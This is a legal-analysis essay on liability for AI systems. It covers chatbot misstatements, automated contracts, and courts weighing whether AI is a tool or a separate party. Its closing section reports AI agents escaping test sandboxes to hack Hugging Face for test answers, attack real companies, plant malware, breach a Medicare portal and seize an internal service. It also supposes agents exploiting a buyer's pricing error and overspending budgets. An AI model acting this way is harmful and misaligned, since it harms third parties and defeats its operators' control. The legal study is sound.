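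The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on the models companies already sell. Providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models, and signatories of the Code have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. If a test showed that a company's agents break out of test environments, the Commission could ask whether its released models share that tendency and what the company did to find out. The exemption would cover the test but not the company's failure to act on the result. The Commission's argument would be weaker if the tested model was very different from anything on sale.

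The Commission already seems to think that some duties apply to accidents in testing. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after OpenAI's models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

OpenAI could also object to the timing. The RubyGems accident happened in May, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, both before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers on 2 August. The Commission could more easily defend a case about how OpenAI has managed the risks of its released models since that date than a fine for the break-in.

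## Is a company bound by what its AI says or agrees to?

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake. German courts have since held companies responsible for false statements by AI systems, while a Chinese court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise. None of them treated the AI as a legal person. The results differ largely because the claimants asked for different things. A company can be liable for a false statement it never meant to make, but it usually owes money under a contract only if it agreed or appeared to agree to the deal.

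### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two tickets and applied for the discount. Air Canada refused it, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

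The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes the "separate legal entity" phrase as the airline's own argument, but it was Rivers's interpretation of that argument. Rivers answered that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. The airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers at work.

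Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare of C$979.48. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf.

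### A clinic and a search engine

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, but a German clinic argued that its chatbot acted autonomously. The clinic's managing directors, doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were not specialists in plastic surgery. The chatbot said they were when asked, and in response to further questions it gave specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic in May 2026. The judgment is available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

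The clinic argued that the chatbot's answers came from statistical calculations, that no human had decided on them and that the texts it had supplied to the chatbot were accurate. The court replied that the chatbot was only a technical means the clinic used to communicate with patients. The court relied on an earlier case about a program that assembled contracts from users' answers. In that case, nobody had approved the individual contracts, but a company had decided to offer the program. It was also easy to prove that the clinic controlled the chatbot, because after the complaint the clinic had added an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the false answers.

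The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A 2025 California law, AB 316, rules out a similar defence. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

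The best-known German ruling concerns Google, which shows AI-written summaries above its search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summaries shown for searches that combined their online shop's name with the German word for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. One summary began by saying that the publisher was indeed known for dubious practices. The summaries linked the publishers to unrelated companies with bad reputations, and their first source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

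German courts usually treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to other people's statements, which has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court held that Google's AI summaries of search results were Google's own statements, because they reworded and restructured the results and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the system and its algorithms. The court added that people need search results to find their way around the internet, but do not need AI summaries.

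The court was also concerned about leaving the publishers without a remedy. They could not sue the websites for claims the websites had never made, so if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, there might be no one liable for the rest. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers, but the court compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects them.

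PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction that awards no damages but carries fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

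### The Berlin court disagrees

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on such liability, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich. But a Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that named its trade marks while listing cheaper imitations. Under EU law, a company uses a trade mark only if it controls the use and the mark appears in its own commercial communication. The court held that the search engine met neither condition, because it did not steer the content of the summaries and only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content.

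Trade mark law explains part of the difference, and so do the facts. The Berlin summaries drew on comparisons that other websites had made, while the Munich summaries contained made-up claims. But the two courts also disagree about whether Google controls its summaries. If it has enough control to be responsible for a false accusation, it is hard to see why it has none over a list of perfumes.

The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could greatly expand liability and encourage companies to block too much. This concern is serious when a summary accurately reports what a website says, because the injured person can sue the website. It is weaker when the AI invents a claim, because the search company is then the only realistic defendant.

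### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked an AI chatbot about a university for a sibling's application. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the chatbot gave wrong information about a campus, insisted it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It also suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*.

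The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed. Liang argued that the chatbot's promise bound its developer. The court held that the chatbot's words did not express legal intent, and Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that nobody had authorised the AI to make binding promises. Liang also claimed to have been misled by the wrong answer. Because the court classed the chatbot as a service, Liang had to prove both fault and harm, but could not show any real loss.

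### Why the same premise leads to different results

An AI that is not a legal person cannot be sued, but that does not settle whether the company is liable. The Canadian and Chinese decisions on wrong information are more alike than they seem, because both required proof that the company was at fault and that the claimant had suffered a loss. Moffatt showed a loss of C$650.88, while Liang had no comparable loss. The Munich publishers had less to prove because German law does not require fault for an injunction against a false and damaging statement.

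Liang's claim to the 100,000 yuan was different because a promise needs someone to make it. The chatbot could not be that person, so Liang had to show that the developer had made the promise through it. Courts usually decide whether someone made a promise by looking at their words and conduct rather than their private intentions. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* gives the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The American court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it.

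Liang would probably lose under that test too, because a reasonable user would not think that a software company had staked 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus. If Moffatt had sued in contract, the airline would have found it hard to argue that nobody could take its offer seriously, because a reasonable customer would believe an airline's website about the airline's own refunds.

The lack of authorisation is a weaker reason for rejecting Liang's claim. If it were enough by itself to defeat a claim, a company could let its chatbot negotiate with customers, keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. Schneier objects to this result because it would reward companies for replacing human staff with AI. The Hangzhou ruling need not lead to this result, since the developer in that case offered a general chatbot and had not put it in charge of sales.

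### Contracts that no human reads

When a company uses software to buy or sell, American law makes it hard to escape the resulting contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can act without a human reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A person and a program can also form a contract.

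UETA links the program's acts to its user. Its text attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and its official commentary explains that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, and it leaves attribution to other law. Gervais and Nay find the missing intention in the decision to deploy the system for transactions.

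The commentary also anticipated that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. UETA's rule about errors protects people dealing with machines. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's ordering system can sometimes undo the purchase if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. The rule does not similarly let a company undo an order when its own program orders 100 by mistake.

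The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), whose lead drafter was DeMott, reaches the same result by treating programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as agents. A program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for its user as any other instrument's would, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), drafted by the United Nations body for international trade law, is gentler on the user. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it recognises contracts that no human reviewed. If the parties have not agreed on how to attribute an automated system's actions, it attributes them to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

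- the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

A surprise is therefore not enough to release the user. The other side must have had reason to notice that something had gone wrong.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how hard it is to determine what somebody knew when only programs were trading. B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its programmer had set a fallback price at which the software would offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, when it lacked market data. That price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

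In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its exchange off from outside prices, and most offers there disappeared. Quoine's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether to close their positions at the only prices left. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

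Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, this defence requires that one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it, so an absurd price alone is not enough. No human on either side was watching the trades, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known between writing the program and the moment of the trades. The programmer had not foreseen that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be doing so by mistake. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about the terms of their trades. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its own terms by cancelling them.

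One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, that trader would obviously have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach makes sense for the program in that case, because a human had chosen the number 10 and could explain it in court. The trial judge had stressed that the software was deterministic, meaning it did only what its programmers had told it to do.

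The approach works much less well for an AI agent built on a language model. Suppose a supplier's AI agent sells kettles and receives an order for 500 at £240 each from a shop that normally pays £24. The agent's log records that the price is probably a typing error and that it should confirm the order before the shop notices. The model's developer knew nothing about kettles, the agent's vendor wrote only general instructions, and the supplier's owner told the agent to maximise profit. A court that looks for a programmer who knew about the mistake will find nobody, so the supplier will keep the money.

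A court could instead treat the log as evidence of what the supplier knew. That would cover this supplier, but the result would depend on whether the agent wrote the suspicion down. Mance's test avoids this problem because the standard is what a reasonable trader would have noticed, which requires no evidence about the state of a machine. The Model Law's second condition works in much the same way. But traders would be less certain that a completed sale is final, which matters in markets where thousands of automated trades may follow from the first one. For an obvious tenfold error, that seems a small drawback compared with letting companies use software to profit from mistakes that their staff could not lawfully exploit.

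### When the assistant overspends

The kitchenware shop's owner told its AI purchasing assistant to spend no more than £5,000 a month. Suppose the assistant orders 500 kettles at £24 each, a total of £12,000, from the shop's usual account. The seller does not know about the limit, so it confirms the order and sets the kettles aside. The owner finds out the next morning.

If a human buyer had placed the order, the shop would probably be bound by apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a principal is bound if its own words or conduct led the other party reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. A private budget does not matter if the seller could not have known about it. The assistant cannot have authority in this sense because it is not a legal agent. But the seller can make a simpler argument, which is that the shop sent an order through its own account and the seller reasonably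 took it at face value. The result changes if the seller had reason to doubt the order:

| What the seller could see | Human buyer | AI assistant as an instrument | UNCITRAL Model Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal order from the shop's account | Shop bound | Shop bound | Shop bound |
| A note in the order giving the £5,000 limit | Shop probably not bound | Shop probably not bound | Seller cannot rely on the order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it |
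| An order for 50,000 kettles from one small shop | Shop probably not bound | Depends on whether the seller must have realised it was a mistake | Seller probably cannot rely on it |

In the second row, the Model Law would not protect the owner if the assistant had already overspent in September and October, because the owner could reasonably have expected it to do so again. The owner would have to rely on ordinary contract law and argue that the seller knew the shop did not want the goods. This first condition may become harder to meet as businesses learn how often AI agents exceed their instructions.

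An owner who is bound may still owe less than the full £12,000. If the owner refuses the kettles and the seller can resell them for £20 each, the seller's basic loss is £4 on each of 500 kettles, or £2,000. The seller might also claim storage costs.

The main practical difference between the assistant and a human buyer is that the assistant cannot be held to account afterwards. An employer can discipline a buyer who ignores the budget, and sometimes recover the loss. A seller who did not know that a human agent lacked both real and apparent authority could usually sue the agent personally. An AI assistant has no money and cannot be sued, so the shop's only likely source of compensation is the assistant's vendor. A claim against the vendor depends on whether it promised that the limit would hold, and software contracts often restrict such promises. The owner would be safer with a limit enforced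 by the shop's bank, or a standing notice to suppliers that any order above £5,000 needs a human's confirmation. A supplier who had received that notice could not reasonably rely on the assistant's order alone.

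## When do courts ask whether AI is a tool or a separate party?

The kitchenware shop can owe money for its assistant's orders without a judge deciding what the assistant is. That question is harder to avoid when a legal rule depends on who is taking part. A phone call may be private from everyone except the people on it. Someone who tells an outsider what a lawyer said may lose the right to keep it secret. Hacking law punishes a person who enters a computer without permission, and copyright requires an author. When AI software listens to a call, enters a computer or draws a picture, one side often calls it a tool, while the other argues that the software, or the company running it, is a separate party.

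### A recorder or an eavesdropper

California's wiretapping law forbids outsiders from intercepting a phone call. According to Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025), the parties to the call are exempt, even if one of them uses a tape recorder. Victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving loss.

*Ambriz v. Google* concerns AI software that Google supplies to call centres. A virtual agent first talks to the caller. If the call passes to a human, the software allegedly keeps recording and analysing it to advise that person, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). Misael Ambriz had called the phone company Verizon, and the court dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 because the wiretapping law exempts telephone companies and their agents. Other callers joined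 the case, and Judge Rita Lin let it go ahead in February 2025. Google's clients included Hulu and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*.

Google argued that it had only given its clients a software tool. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* describes two tests that courts have used for this argument. Under the extension test, a vendor counts as an extension of its client unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the vendor is an outsider if it could use the data that way, even if it never does. Lin chose the capability test. The tests give different answers only in the middle case:

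| What the vendor does with the calls | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot use them for itself | Client's recorder | Client's recorder |
| Could use them for itself but does not | Client's recorder | Outside listener |
| Uses them to improve its own products | Outside listener | Outside listener |

Neither test depends on how sophisticated the software is. Under the capability test, the vendor of a basic recording program would be an outsider if the vendor could mine the calls for data. An advanced voice assistant that a shop ran entirely on its own computers would probably still count as the shop's recorder.

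The capability test helps callers, who can rarely find out what a vendor does with their calls, but a vendor can also be penalized under it even if it did nothing with the calls. At $5,000 a call, 10,000 calls would cost $50 million.

In August 2025 Susan Illston, another judge in California, applied the capability test to ConverseNow, whose AI voice assistant takes orders for Domino's Pizza (Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025)). Both rulings only let the lawsuits proceed. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* reports more than a dozen similar suits filed after *Ambriz*, but predicts that defendants will argue that the mere ability to misuse data is not the concrete injury that federal courts require.

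### Telling a chatbot about a court case

On 10 February 2026, two American courts gave opposite rulings on whether a litigant's opponents could see material the litigant had prepared with a chatbot.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million and pleaded not guilty. Once he knew he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. Some of what he typed had come from his lawyers. The FBI later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice.

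Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim and published his reasons a week later in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He explained that Claude is not a lawyer, which alone defeated the claim. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train Claude on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

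Parts of the opinion seem to treat Claude as a person. Rakoff called it a third party and wrote that Heppner had given up any privilege in his lawyers' information by sharing it with "Claude and Anthropic". But Rakoff also considered the argument that using Claude is more like using a word processor, and found that Heppner would still lose, because privilege requires a trusting relationship between humans.

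Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have worked like an outside expert who helps a lawyer and is covered by the privilege. According to the National Law Review, no court had yet ruled on a case in which a client used a business version of an AI system on a lawyer's instructions.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer for discrimination without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to help draft her court filings. The company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand because the material was work product, which means it was prepared for a lawsuit. A person gives up this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands (Smith Haughey's *Are AI Conversations Protected Like Lawyer Conversations?*). Patti added that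 AI programs are "tools, not persons". He reasoned that if uploading a document were enough to lose protection, almost nothing written with modern software would be protected (Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*).

Warner would probably have won without the remark about tools. Under the same rule, her draft would normally have stayed protected even if she had shown it to a friend, because the friend, though a person, would not have been an opponent.

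Heppner also claimed work product protection and lost, for a reason unrelated to AI. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* points out that the same rule would apply to notes a client wrote by hand. Warner, by contrast, was doing a lawyer's work herself. Rakoff's narrow view of the doctrine is open to dispute. He expressly disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district, and McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of his ruling surprising.

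Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the *Heppner* ruling by arguing that a chatbot works like someone the user is talking to. That describes the user's experience well, but the provider's access to the conversation seems more important for confidentiality. Using a chatbot that ran on Heppner's own laptop, with no connection to Anthropic, would have felt just as much like a conversation but disclosed nothing to anyone.

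### A vendor that helps choose who gets hired

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has suffered from anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. The American laws he relied on mainly cover employers, and Workday was not the employer for these jobs.

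Lin, who later decided *Ambriz*, dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley then added the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that the discrimination laws also cover employers' agents. Lin allowed the agent theory to proceed in July 2024.

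In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the possible agent is Workday, which can legally be an agent because it is a company. Its software is still a tool, but what the software did mattered because Workday could be an agent only if employers had handed over part of the job of choosing staff. Workday argued that it merely supplied a tool that applied the employers' criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Judge Lin disagreed because the software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no human had considered his application.

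If a shop owner sets a filter that removes applicants without a driving licence, the owner makes the decision and the software only carries it out. But if the owner asks for the best five of 60 applicants and the software determines what counts as "best", the vendor has taken over part of the owner's job. Under Lin's reasoning, the more autonomy the software has, the easier it is to sue the vendor.

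Lin also wanted to avoid a gap in the law. Before an earlier hearing, she had asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Employers unaware of the filter would not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor might escape liability because it was not an employer. Lin warned that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination laws, as Workforce Bulletin reports.

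The ruling established only that Mobley's allegations were plausible. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

### Who visits the website?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

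Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had kept entering Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). In March 2026 a trial judge barred the Assistant from Amazon on similar grounds, holding that users' permission did not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused that order within days and cancelled it on 4 August.

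The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals court read this word as referring to a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). But this did not settle the case, because the tool took directions from two parties. The shopper told the Assistant what to find, and Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for getting around the site.

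The court treated the shopper as the one accessing Amazon because of how Comet works. As Wilson Sonsini explains, the browser on the shopper's computer fetches the page from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so in the court's view Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers. The judges also noted that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

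This reasoning may not protect an agent that runs in its vendor's data centre, as the kitchenware shop's assistant does, because the vendor's machines would then contact the seller's site. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. It is odd for protection to depend on where an agent runs, since the agent may do exactly the same things on the site either way.

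The court did not decide whether a user's permission is enough when the site's owner objects. It limited its ruling to "access" under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks whether this exposes the shoppers to claims from Amazon.

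Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a message saying that unauthorised AI agents breach conditions its customers have accepted. Treating the AI as a tool may help Amazon with that argument, because if the shopper is the one visiting the site, the shopper is also breaking its conditions.

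### A machine named as the author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register a copyright in a picture it made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing the machine as the author. The US Copyright Office refused. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that an author must be human. The Copyright Act does not define "author". But according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, the court noted that whenever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that authors use.

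On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal without giving reasons. The ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it (Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026)).

People can still own copyright in work they make with AI's help. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had presented the picture as the machine's own work. In the liability cases, a court that calls an AI system a tool usually finds a person or company responsible for it. Here the court treated the system as a tool but credited nobody with the picture, which has no copyright.

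### Do control, data and reliance explain the results?

The word "tool" does not predict who wins:

| Case | Who called the AI a tool or mere software | Result | What mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz* | Google | Google lost its motion | Google could allegedly use the calls itself |
| *Heppner* | Some commentators, but Rakoff thought the comparison counted against privilege | Heppner lost | Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic could disclose the chats |
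| *Warner* | The judge | Warner won | Her material had not gone to her opponent |
| *Mobley* | Workday | Workday stayed in the case | Employers had allegedly handed over part of the decision |
| *Amazon* | The appeals court | Perplexity won the appeal | Only the shopper's computer contacted Amazon |
| *Thaler* | The appeals court | Thaler lost | The law requires a human author |

Judges may be deciding these cases by who controls the system, who can use its data and who relied on it, rather than by what the system is called. The question of who can use the data explains *Ambriz* and much of *Heppner*. In *Heppner*, Rakoff relied on what Anthropic's policy allowed the company to do and did not ask whether it had disclosed anything, which resembles the capability test. In *Warner*, Patti came closer to the extension test because he asked whether the material was likely to reach an opponent.

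In *Mobley*, employers allegedly relied on software to reject job applicants for them. Reliance also mattered in Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, which succeeded because he had reasonably trusted the airline's chatbot.

Control is a less reliable explanation. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions on where to go on Amazon's site, and Workday's software showed employers whom to consider. Both companies influenced the result, but Lin found the claim against Workday plausible, while the appeals court thought Amazon's hacking claim against Perplexity would probably fail. The difference probably comes from the statutes, since discrimination law expressly covers agents and the hacking law is a criminal statute aimed at intruders. But this doesn't fully explain the rulings, because California's wiretapping law is also part of its criminal code, and Lin and Illston still chose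 the test that favours callers.

*Thaler* is an exception to the pattern because Thaler had built and controlled the machine, nobody else's data was at stake, and nobody had relied on the picture. The court only had to decide whether the Copyright Act allows a machine to be an author.

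## Who answers when an AI agent breaks into a computer system?

A shopper had asked Perplexity's shopping assistant to visit Amazon, but in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems that no human had told them to enter. Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done this, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent. Nobody can prosecute or sue the agent, so a victim has to make a claim against the company that ran it. Whether the company is liable depends on which law the victim uses and, under most of the available laws, on what the company's staff knew and did.

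### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for the answers to the test. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

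Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents had broken in. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI linked it to its own test, and announced this the next day. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

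Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three incidents, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information as an exercise. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

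| Model | What it did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No worse than the other cases, on a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public repository | The software ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
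| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real | Unauthorised access |

These cases do not include a separate incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In July, Anthropic thought its first three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it changed its mind and called the models' conduct reckless because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

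Nobody had asked for hacking in the Australian case, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for it in those tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, almost 12 weeks later, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. According to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026), the incident may also have compromised three other government systems.

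### Hacking law looks for a human who meant it

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking law in the Amazon case, generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the legal scholar Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on rogue AI that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to what agents do, though he agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains that Australian prosecutors must also prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, which could be hard if the AI acted of its own accord.

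OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack targets that were part of a test, and OpenAI can consent to attacks on its own machines. A prosecutor would need to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, or knew they were doing so and let them continue. OpenAI's report describes no such person. The prosecutor could not rely on the agents' own pursuit of Hugging Face instead, because the law has no way to attribute a program's purpose to the company as it would an employee's.

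American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, generally when a person believed that something was very probably happening and took steps to avoid finding out. Missing or misjudging a warning is not enough.

Anthropic's finding that Claude was reckless would not help a prosecutor either, because it does not show that any employee saw the risk.

Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in The National (2026), said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers, not his marketing team, would have written his press release. The comparison is fair as a complaint about OpenAI's tone, but a human hacker knows whose computer he is entering, and hacking law punishes people for entering knowingly. The American statute also lets victims sue for some losses, but they must prove the same intentional access, so a civil claim by Hugging Face would probably fail for the same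 reason as a prosecution.

### Was it careless to keep testing?

Negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. OpenAI's own report supplies much of the evidence about care. The agents had access to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they repeatedly misused it:

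- By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the service offline. The next day, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it.
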